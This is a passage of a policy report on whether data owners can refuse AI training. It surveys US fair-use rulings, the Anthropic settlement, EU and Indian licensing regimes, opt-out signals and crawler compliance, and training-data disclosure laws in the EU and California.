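Anthropic had saved more than seven million pirated copies of books in a "central library", whether or not it planned to train on them, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) points out that the 2025 rulings don't broadly protect developers from liability for acquiring or keeping data unlawfully. An owner who can't object to training may therefore still be able to object to a pirated copy.

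In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta with obvious reluctance. Like Alsup, he considered training highly transformative, but he took the threat of competing books much more seriously. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the thirteen authors lost because they offered no meaningful evidence that the output of Meta's model, Llama, was diluting the market for their books. The ruling covers only those authors. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes Chhabria's view that plaintiffs "will often win" such cases with better market evidence. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) attributes Meta's victory to poor lawyering.

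The two judges agreed on the first fair-use factor, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) sees a developing consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. Whether owners can refuse in the United States may therefore depend on market harm, which varies a lot with the kind of text. A publisher of exam questions or stock-market reports could probably show lost sales more easily than a novelist could, and someone who posts on forums for free would find it very hard.

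### The law at the end of 2026

Neither ruling binds other courts, and no American court seems to have decided fair use in another generative-AI case by late November 2026. A March post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) described only one such decision as likely that year, in music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics.

At one hearing in that case, the judge appeared open to Anthropic's fair-use defence (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called its fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Music publishers also accused Anthropic and its chief executive of copying lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed those claims but let the publishers amend their complaint (Law360's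 *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

The combined cases against OpenAI in New York, including the one brought by *The New York Times*, could matter more. The final written arguments on fair use were due on 6 November, and the Justice Department has backed OpenAI. On 5 November, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the general question as unsettled. Copyright owners filed eight more AI lawsuits that month, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

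An American publisher can tell a developer not to train on its archive, but for now neither knows whether the courts would side with the publisher. That uncertainty gives owners some bargaining power, because a developer that loses could owe up to $150,000 for each work it wilfully infringed.

### The Bartz settlement

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion before the trial over its pirated library. This is the largest known copyright settlement in American history. It covers 482,460 books, at about $3,000 each. Damages for the same books could have reached about $72 billion at the legal maximum, so Anthropic had a strong reason to settle even though the court had ruled in its favor on training.

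The court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, an unusually high share. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the remainder at around $3,127 for each claimed work. An author whose publishing contract is still in force normally splits this amount equally with the publisher.

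Three notices of appeal followed. Law firms outside the class's legal team filed two, over lawyers' fees. A class member filed the third, objecting to the size of the payments and the exclusion of books not registered with the US Copyright Office. The writer Courtney Milan, cited by Writer Beware, speculated that this third appeal could delay payment, perhaps substantially, if the class member refiled it in the proper form by the deadline.

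Under the settlement, owners gave up claims over Anthropic's copying of the listed books for training up to 25 August 2025, but they did not grant Anthropic a licence. They kept any claims about what Claude writes and about anything Anthropic did from that date on. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, and some of them are suing Anthropic separately.

Anthropic must also destroy its pirated copies once all the litigation has ended, according to Writer Beware (2025). The trained models are unaffected. Some class members asked the court to order the deletion of models, require Claude to name its sources or set up a licensing scheme. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) rejects these requests as going beyond the settlement. It also cites Anthropic's statement that none of its commercially released language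 models had trained on any part of the two pirated collections. If so, there was no commercial model to delete on those grounds, though the statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic never released.

Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) quotes an Anthropic lawyer as saying that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". The ruling still stands, but it is one trial judge's decision. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, expects the cost of the settlement to encourage more licensing. That seems likely for companies that might otherwise download books from pirate sites. A company that buys and scans its books would face less legal risk, at least before a judge who agreed with Alsup.

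The settlement is a poor model for controlling frontier development, because Anthropic paid for past conduct and went on building models. Courts can order a company to stop infringing, but Chambers, citing the music publishers' dispute, describes them as cautious about broad injunctions in AI cases. If data owners can win only money, a wealthy developer can treat infringement as a business expense.

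### What the alternatives leave the owner

Fair use is one of four broad ways to treat training on published work. They differ in whether an owner can refuse, and so in who could attach conditions to a developer's conduct:

| Regime | Can the owner refuse? | Is the owner paid? | Who could set safety conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair use | No, if the developer has a lawful copy | No | Nobody, through copyright |
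| EU exception with rights reservation | Yes, by declaring it, except against scientific research | Only if the owner reserves rights and sells a licence | An owner who has reserved rights |
| Voluntary licensing | Yes | As agreed | The owner, by contract |
| Statutory licence | No | Yes, at a rate set under the law | The legislature, or a body it empowers |

Voluntary licensing belongs in this list only where developers need permission. Publishers also sell licences in the United States, but developers there may not need them.

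Data owners can also refuse without relying on copyright. A laboratory can keep its results on its own computers, and a website can require an account and a contract. These methods work under all four regimes as long as the material stays private.

### The EU's rights reservation

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Research organisations and cultural institutions may copy, for scientific research, works they can lawfully access, and owners can't opt out. Anyone else, including a commercial developer, may copy lawfully accessible works unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

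An owner who does nothing has in effect agreed. This suits developers, because most people who publish online have never heard of the rule. The rule still gives a determined owner more than American fair use does, since an owner who reserves the right can demand payment or a promise to act safely. Much depends on how an owner must express the reservation, which is still disputed.

The research exception may leave a gap. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit, for copying one of his pictures while compiling a dataset for training image models. A Hamburg appeals court ruled that the dataset fell within an exception (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *World Map Copyright Cases*, 2026). Companies can then train on what a nonprofit has assembled. A company that downloads the pictures itself makes new copies and should still have to respect any reservations, but the nonprofit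 has already done much of the work of finding and labelling the pictures.

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and that the copyright exception for analysing text did not cover memorisation. A developer may therefore need permission for text its models can repeat, even when the owner never opted out.

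### The market in voluntary licences

Voluntary deals give owners the most control, because the parties can agree on any lawful terms. The largest reported deals, such as News Corp's and Reddit's, bring in tens of millions of dollars a year. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists existing licences, including collective ones, and calls the market "robust and expanding".

Book and journal publishers have made some of the better-documented deals. In 2024, HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per title for a three-year licence to train on older non-fiction books, with the publisher receiving the same amount. Authors could decline. The licence cost $5,000 per title in total, more than Anthropic paid per book to settle a piracy claim, but it also permitted future training. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft that year for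 an initial fee of more than $10 million and further payments through 2027.

These deals usually last a few years and tend to be non-exclusive, so the owner can license the same text to several developers. When a training licence expires, the developer has to stop using the files, but the owner has bargaining power at renewal only if the developer needs the text again for its next model.

Owners also have little leverage over a developer that expects to win in court or escape notice. Meta discussed licences for books, and its staff took the question to Mark Zuckerberg. In spring 2023, the company decided instead to train on LibGen, a pirate library it had already downloaded, according to Chhabria's ruling as PayAuthors summarises it. Refusing to sell would therefore not have kept the authors' books from Meta.

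### India's proposal: payment without refusal

A statutory licence solves some of these problems by removing the negotiation. Copyright law already contains examples. In the United States, once a songwriter has released a song, any musician can record a cover by paying a rate set under federal law, even if the songwriter objects. In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished a "property rule", under which a buyer needs the owner's consent, from a "liability rule", under which the buyer can take the thing and pay a price that someone else sets.

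India has produced the most complete proposal for applying a liability rule to AI. In December 2025, a committee set up by the government's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade recommended a mandatory blanket licence. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, without asking anyone.
2. Owners could not withhold their works.
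3. A developer that commercialised its system would pay a share of the revenue, at a rate set by a committee that the government appoints.
4. A central non-profit body would collect the money and pass it on to owners through the organisations that represent them.

The committee published its paper for public comment, and putting the scheme into force would require a change to India's Copyright Act.

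This has advantages over private deals. A small developer would get the same access as Google and pay little until it earned revenue, which answers much of EFF's argument about competition. An author without a lawyer could receive some payment. Because no owner could refuse, the scheme would also avoid the "tragedy of the anticommons" that Biga describes.

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, dissented and wanted a text-and-data-mining exception that let owners opt out. The industry would apparently rather let some owners refuse than pay all of them. That makes sense if most owners never opt out and developers can do without the data of those who do. Fan and colleagues' results on opt-outs suggest that this arrangement would be good for developers.

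The Indian scheme would remove owners' power to set conditions on access, including safety conditions. A university could not withhold its published papers from a developer whose safety record it disliked, and a publisher could not make access depend on testing before release, because the developer would already have permission by law. Other schemes would likewise limit owners to asking for money, to the extent that they guarantee access in return for payment.

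The law could give that power to the state instead. A legislature could grant the blanket licence only to developers that tested their models and reported the results, and a regulator could suspend it for those that didn't. A developer without the licence would then be infringing the copyright in almost everything it trained on. This would be a stronger threat than any single publisher could make, and developers could not avoid it by buying from a less demanding publisher. In this respect, the conditional licence resembles the authorisation law behind Chan and colleagues' public data trust.

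India's payment rule would be a bad place to attach safety conditions, though, because the royalty is due only when a developer commercialises a system. That is too late to address the risks of theft or internal use before release, so the conditions would have to apply before training began. A legislature willing to write them could also impose them directly on developers above a compute threshold, as California has done with its reporting duties, without first reforming copyright. The case for using a data licence would then depend on its penalty being more effective than the alternatives, and a fine or a ban on releasing the model might work just as well.

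### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed changes in both directions. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes several bills that would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. One of them, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, would let people sue a company that used their work without express prior consent. That would replace the uncertainty of fair use with something close to a property rule. The more modest TRAIN Act would let copyright owners see training records to find out whether a developer had used their work, but it wouldn't decide whether the use was lawful. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

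In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House took the view that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but said that Congress should leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability. Such an exemption would remove one of the main obstacles that Vincent, Prewitt and Li identify in their plan for collective bargaining over data.

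The two parts of the framework work against each other. A collective can bargain over published text only if developers need its permission. If the courts adopt the administration's view of fair use, developers could train on lawful copies of that text without accepting the collective's terms. The collective could still sell convenient access, cleaner files and its members' unpublished material.

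## Do opt-out signals and consent registries keep data out of training?

Even where the law lets owners refuse, a refusal only works if developers find it and act on it. An owner can post a notice for crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), pay or ask a network company to block them, or add a work to a shared list. Blocking can help even in countries where copyright gives the owner no right to refuse. But all three methods work better on pages developers haven't collected yet than on copies they already have.

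### robots.txt

The most common notice is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that lists which pages crawlers may fetch. A site owner can ask OpenAI to keep its training crawler, GPTBot, off the whole site with two lines, one naming the crawler and one disallowing every page. The engineer Martijn Koster proposed the file in 1994 after crawlers had overloaded servers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining robots.txt*). The original text described the arrangement as "not enforced by anybody", and under the current standard the file's rules are not a form of access authorisation.

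Each robots.txt file covers a single host, so a blog and a shop on separate subdomains need separate files. An owner who wants to block one crawler without blocking them all also has to know its name. OpenAI published GPTBot's name only in August 2023, months after it released GPT-4. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" because it stops only direct scraping. A developer can still get the same pages from someone who has copied them.

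Some opt-out signals don't stop the crawler. Google lets sites refuse AI training by naming "Google-Extended" in robots.txt, but its search crawler still fetches their pages. Site owners have to trust Google not to train on those pages, because their traffic records wouldn't show whether it had.

Robots.txt files have somewhat more force in Europe. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to following them.

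### Newer signals

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, started a working group in January 2025 to give owners a clearer way to state their preferences about AI. The group planned to finish that September, but the final call for comments went badly, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). By a March 2026 meeting, the group was cutting contentious terms to reach a minimum version.

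Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (draft of 19 August 2026) has only two categories, AI training and search. An owner can allow or disallow each, and a category left out counts as "unknown". A site that refuses training would write "train-ai=n". If two statements about the same file conflict, the more restrictive one applies. Allowing search also allows the training of models used only for search, so the two choices aren't fully separate.

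The main definitions in the draft still lacked consensus, and the draft warns that "Preferences are not a security mechanism." Even with a finished standard, developers could decide whether to comply, unless a law or contract required them to.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets owners set a price for the use of their work. A group of publishers and technology companies launched it in September 2025 and released version 1.0 that December. A line in robots.txt points to a file of licence terms, which might require attribution, a fee for each crawl, or a fee each time a model uses the work in an answer. Owners can also join the RSL Collective, which negotiates for its members. A crawler can ignore RSL as easily as robots.txt, so owners who want to enforce their terms need some way to block crawlers that ignore them.

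### Blocking and charging at the network level

Cloudflare can block unwanted crawlers for many site owners, because visitors to more than 20% of web domains pass through its network. If it recognises a crawler that the owner has refused, it can decline to deliver the page. The company introduced a one-click block in 2025. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, describes the separate controls it added in July 2026 for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents acting for a user. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by August the company had made refusing AI training the default for ad-funded domains.

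Crawlers that collect pages for both search and training were harder to handle. Cloudflare planned to block Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers from 15 September on sites that refused training, which could have removed those sites from search results. On that day, it instead announced in *Have it both ways* (2026) that it had agreed a shared approach with the three companies under which sites could refuse training and stay in search. Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, according to Southern (2026) in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Microsoft's Bing plans to honour the robots.txt version from early 2027, Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*.

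For the largest search companies, then, Cloudflare replaced a planned block with a promise. This was probably sensible, since few sites can do without appearing in Google. Even blocking ordinary AI crawlers seems to reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land (2026) describes a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked them through robots.txt lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

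Cloudflare has also tried charging for crawling. Its pay-per-crawl scheme let a site set a price for a page and deliver it only if the crawler's operator agreed to pay. *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company began shifting to payment when content appears in AI results, working with You.com and Ceramic.ai. The newer approach suits live search better than training, because a developer can train on a page for years without ever showing it to anyone.

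A crawler can still get past a network block by pretending to be an ordinary browser. *terms.txt* (2026) cites Cloudflare's evidence that the AI search company Perplexity crawled sites without identifying itself. Cloudflare's main sanction is to withdraw a crawler's trusted status across its network. This should deter a company that needs continuing access to the web, but not one that has already downloaded the data it wants.

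### Registries and copies

A consent registry collects refusals in one place, so developers can check one list instead of every site. The best-known is the Do Not Train registry, run by the start-up Spawning. It began with a search tool that let artists find their pictures in LAION-5B, a public list of image addresses and captions, and opt them out. By March 2023 the registry listed about 80 million images, nearly all of them from agreements with platforms such as Shutterstock and ArtStation. Stability AI agreed to exclude them from an upcoming version of its image generator. No law requires other developers to consult the list.

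The EU's Intellectual Property Office published a long study of opt-outs in May 2025, and a draft European Parliament report that year proposed that the office run a central register. Owners in Europe still relied mainly on notices attached to websites in October 2026, when Lawenda (2026) surveyed them for *Who sets the consent signal?*

Many rights holders don't want a registry. In an October 2026 letter to Australia's prime minister, dozens of their organisations called registries "burdensome" and robots.txt "unworkable" (News/Media Alliance, 2026). They said that experience in the EU showed opt-outs don't work in practice, and they want developers to ask permission first.

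Copies are a problem for any of these systems. Suppose a writer posted a short story on her own website in 2021. A magazine republished it, a reader pasted it into a forum, and Common Crawl archived her page in 2022. A developer downloaded a dataset made from that archive in 2023 and trained a model on it. In 2026 she refuses AI training by every available method:

| Copy of the story | robots.txt on her site | Network block on her site | Registry of web addresses | Registry with content matching |
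|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own page, on future visits | Covered if the crawler obeys | Covered if Cloudflare recognises the crawler | Covered if the developer checks | Covered if the developer checks |
| The magazine and the forum | Missed | Missed | Missed unless she lists each address | Covered if the developer checks |
| The 2022 archive and the 2023 dataset | Missed unless the developer applies her new file to old text | Missed | Covered if the developer checks and the dataset kept the address | Covered if the developer checks |
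| The trained model | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The first three methods attach her refusal to a location, which makes them easy to run. But they don't cover the magazine's copy, which has a different address, and the magazine controls the robots.txt there. Developers can apply new refusals to text they collected earlier, as Apertus's developers did, but only if they choose to.

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* that once a site's content had been indexed, adding a robots.txt file or taking the site offline mostly failed to stop chatbots from repeating it. They built 20 websites that gave each visiting scraper different invented details, such as a person's home town, and then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. The details in each answer showed which scraper had supplied them. The chatbots were looking the sites up rather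 than recalling them from training, but a training dataset can preserve old pages in the same way.

A refusal attached to the story itself would cover every copy, but the developer would need a way to recognise the story. Comparing exact files isn't enough, because a single corrected typo makes two files different. A common solution is to break each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and measure how many they share:

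J = (sequences in both texts) / (sequences in either text)

A 1,000-word story has 996 such sequences. If the magazine changed one word in the middle, five of them would change. The two versions would then share 991 of 1,001 sequences in total, so J would be 0.99. A 200-word extract on the forum has 196 sequences, all of them in the story, but J is only about 0.20. A cut-off of 0.8 would catch the magazine's version and miss the extract. The developer could instead measure how much of the shorter text appears in the longer one, which would catch the extract but also flag a book review that quoted a paragraph.

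Developers already use similar matching methods to remove duplicates from training data, so checking that data against a registry is computationally feasible. Running the registry would be harder, because it would need a copy or fingerprint of every registered work and a way to confirm that the person registering it owns it. The matching would still miss translations and close paraphrases.

### How many sites refuse, and who decides

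For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited 14,000 web domains used in three large training datasets. In the year to April 2024, the share of tokens covered by robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost zero to about 5% overall, and to more than 25% for the most important domains.

Opting out is still uncommon on the web as a whole. Lawenda checked 3.4 million working websites in five European countries in October 2026, and the share opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others. In November, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) found that 6,368 of the 10,000 most-visited sites had a readable robots.txt file, and 16.8% of those blocked GPTBot. It had first reported 25.2%, because it counted sites that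 denied it access to the file as blocking every crawler.

Lists of sites taken from Common Crawl also understate how often sites opt out, because Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt and leaves out sites that block it. Lawenda compared its Slovak list with a random sample from the country's domain registry and estimated that the list missed about a third of opt-outs.

Many of these refusals aren't the site owner's decision. In the Czech Republic, 78% came from a default setting on Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Shoptet seems to have added the setting in August or early September 2026, and without it the Czech refusal rate would have been 0.84%. About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carried the refusal. Squarespace has a similar setting that owners have to turn on themselves, and only 0.19% of its sites had it on.

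Cloudflare's figure is much higher, with 17% of its sites blocking AI training, according to Rijo. Lawenda's method can't detect blocks that operate inside Cloudflare's network, which may explain part of the difference.

### How often crawlers obey

The big companies' training crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt when tested. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), researchers set up websites and recorded which crawlers followed the file. Seven did, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, read the file and ignored it. Of 23 crawlers run by smaller third parties, 20 never fetched the file.

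*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tracked 130 self-identified bots through a university's web logs for 40 days while the researchers changed the robots.txt rules. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules.

Two companies that sell tools for managing bots report very different rates of compliance with robots.txt. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports that bots follow the file 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed it in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. Known Agents counts all bots, including search crawlers, while TollBit counts only AI bots and treats any request for a disallowed page as a bypass. TollBit also sells a paywall for bots, so it benefits if publishers think robots.txt is failing.

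AI "page fetchers" load a page because a user asked a question. PPC Land reports TollBit's figures on them for the first half of 2026. On European sites, about 15% of the fetchers TollBit identified reached pages that robots.txt disallowed. OpenAI's fetcher did so on nearly half of the sites that had named it. OpenAI and Perplexity say robots.txt may not apply to these visits because a person requested them. Anthropic says all its bots follow the file.

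The 15% applies to page fetchers, which do a different job from training crawlers, so it isn't a failure rate for training opt-outs. There is less recent evidence on training crawlers, and none of these studies can fully count scrapers that hide their identity. Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots' scrapers presented themselves as ordinary browsers. More of the conflict may also be moving to live retrieval. TollBit's data showed training crawls falling by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025 while live retrieval grew by about a third, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

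### Lawsuits over bypassed blocks

Ignoring robots.txt is not clearly illegal in the United States. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI broke the law against circumventing technical protections for copyrighted work when it crawled the publisher's sites despite their robots.txt files. A federal judge in New York dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. A password or a network block is more likely to qualify for legal protection because it controls access.

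In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had used Reddit's data without permission and that its bots had visited more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped them. Anthropic disputes the claims, which rest mainly on Reddit's user agreement and the burden on Reddit's servers rather than on copyright. That October, Reddit also sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, accusing them of collecting Reddit posts from Google's search results. If the accusation is true, blocking crawlers on Reddit's own site could not have stopped them.

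### A deletion registry with legal force

California runs a registry that companies are legally required to act on, though it covers personal information rather than creative work. The Delete Act of 2023 set up the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to reach every registered broker with a single request. Brokers had to start acting on these requests that August.

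At least every 45 days, a broker must download the list, delete the matching records and tell its contractors to do the same. It must keep deleting any new information it acquires about those people. Starting in 2028, it will need an independent audit every three years. The fine is $200 per request for each day of delay, so a broker that ignored 10,000 requests for a month could owe $60 million. Spawning can't penalize a developer that ignores its list.

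The platform also attaches each request to a person rather than a web address. Brokers compare scrambled versions of details such as email addresses and phone numbers with their own records, so a match doesn't depend on where the information came from. Matching these details is much easier than recognising an edited story, because an email address is short and usually has a standard form.

The law has a limited effect on AI training. It exempts much publicly available information, doesn't cover what a company collects from its own customers, and doesn't require anyone to remove what a trained model has learned. But it can keep some personal records out of future sales to developers. A 2025 amendment also requires brokers to disclose whether they have sold data to developers of generative AI in the past year.

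A copyright registry could use the same duty to check, daily fines and audits. Owners would first need a legal right to refuse the use of their work in training, which they may not have in many places.

### What registries could do for safety

One person's refusal barely changes a model, so opt-out signals and consent registries give leverage over frontier developers only if someone pools many refusals and can offer to lift them in return for something.

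Platforms already combine some sites' opt-outs. Shoptet created most of the Czech opt-outs with one setting, and agreements with platforms supplied most of Spawning's early list. But neither arrangement included a request for developers to behave more safely. Developers also probably wouldn't concede much to get product descriptions from online shops, and Fan and colleagues' experiment suggests that the same is true of content from most sites that opt out.

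Pooling by default may also be legally weak. Lawenda notes that it is unsettled under EU law whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's own decision. If it doesn't, developers could lawfully ignore many of the refusals. Asking each owner to choose would solve that problem, but judging by the Squarespace figure, very few would opt out.

The signals are also too simple to express safety terms. The IETF draft allows "yes", "no" or no answer about training, but not "only if the developer tests the model before release". An extension could add conditions, and a contract can already override the signal. But without a body to negotiate and enforce the terms, developers could ignore the more detailed signals too.

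A registry might be more useful for hazardous data if a regulator gave large developers fingerprints of the restricted files and required them to search their training data for matches, with penalties like California's. A public list of dangerous pathogen datasets would tell malicious users what to look for, and only cooperative developers would leave the data out. The required searches would catch leaked copies wherever they came from and wouldn't depend on millions of people opting out. The regulator would still need a way to check that a developer had searched everything it trained on.

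## Can anyone check what a model was trained on?

A regulator that told developers to leave out dangerous pathogen data, or to respect every opt-out, would need to check whether they had complied. The simplest way is to require developers to disclose what they used, as the EU and California now do. Neither has obtained much detail so far, and confirming a disclosure requires other evidence. Researchers are also developing tests that look for traces of particular texts in a finished model.

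### The EU's public summary

Anyone who has placed a new general-purpose model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary of its training data. Providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form, which asks for more detail about some sources than others:

| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
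|---|---|
| All text together | One of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones (over 3% of the public data of that type), and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
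| Crawled websites | The crawlers' names, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it |

The size ranges are too broad to be of much use to a regulator. A compute-optimal model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP uses about 5.8 trillion tokens, so it falls in the same range as a model trained on 2 billion tokens. Developers have to disclose little about licensed data, so News Corp's deal with OpenAI would appear as a ticked box. The Commission left these gaps deliberately to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the Commission for accepting ranges where the group had wanted exact figures on size, composition and provenance.

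The list of domains is the most useful part, because a newspaper can check whether its site is on it. The owner of a small site probably can't check this way, and the Commission only recommends that providers answer questions about sites they haven't listed. Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the template doesn't make clear how to measure the size of a site's content, or whether to rank text and images together.

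The summary would be of little use to a regulator worried about biological weapons. Providers must describe how they removed illegal content such as terrorist material, but a published virus genome isn't illegal, so a provider that filtered out viral data could submit the same summary as one that kept all of it.

### What providers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that had published nothing in the required form. The AI Office couldn't yet enforce the duty, which seems to have mattered. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days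 before enforcement began.

By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 public summaries of training data and thought another 20 models should have had one. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The grades are the lab's own, but some omissions are plain. No provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl without saying which version, so nobody could look up which pages they had taken. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, without saying whether it did. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

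It can also be hard to tell which models a summary covers. Google published one document for a whole family of models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab couldn't work out why. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Providers are supposed to update a summary when further training changes it materially, but if the summary stays the same, a reader can't tell whether later releases used no significant new data or OpenAI hadn't updated it.

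The number of summaries has kept rising, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the companies included developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that keeps ignoring the Commission risks a fine, and the maximum for breaking the summary rule is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have fined any company over a summary.

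The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, not whether a particular book was in the training data. It would struggle to do more: *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that the Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) mentions a new whistleblower tool. This may be a better way to catch a false summary, since some of the developer's staff will know what went into the model.

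The Act also requires a confidential file that seems more useful than the public summary. Under Annex XI, a provider must record where its data came from, how it selected and filtered the data, and how much compute it used for training, and must give the file to the AI Office on request. The file can include trade secrets because officials see it and competitors don't, but the provider still writes it.

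### California's summary and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. Developers must post documentation that includes a "high-level summary" of the training datasets (California Civil Code section 3111). *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) counts twelve categories of required information, including how the developer acquired and cleaned the data and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material.

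In practice, the disclosures have been very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists categories most people could have guessed: publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares what policymakers want from these laws to nutrition labels, but nutrition labels also give quantities. Orr mainly objects that even a complete list of contents would not explain why they were included, such as how a crawler chooses which pages to fetch.

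xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). xAI appealed. California's reply was that AB 2013 regulates only commercial speech, because it requires facts that help consumers choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The appeal was still pending in late October, according to Orr.

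OpenAI's page makes xAI's trade-secret claim look weak, since it's hard to see what a competitor could learn from the page. But this doesn't help the law's supporters much, because a court would have to take the claim more seriously if California demanded more detail.

### AB 412 and the missing records

A second California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify and disclose the individual registered copyrighted works they trained on. Under the version in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), an owner who didn't receive the list could sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. Legislators have since amended the bill, and it was before the state Senate in June 2026.

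EFF objects that nobody could compile the list. In an article Techdirt republished that month, it explains that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works to compare a dataset with. Some owners don't have to deposit a publicly viewable copy, so a software company can register code that no developer could recognise. A poem on a message board usually comes with no sign of who owns it or whether they registered it.

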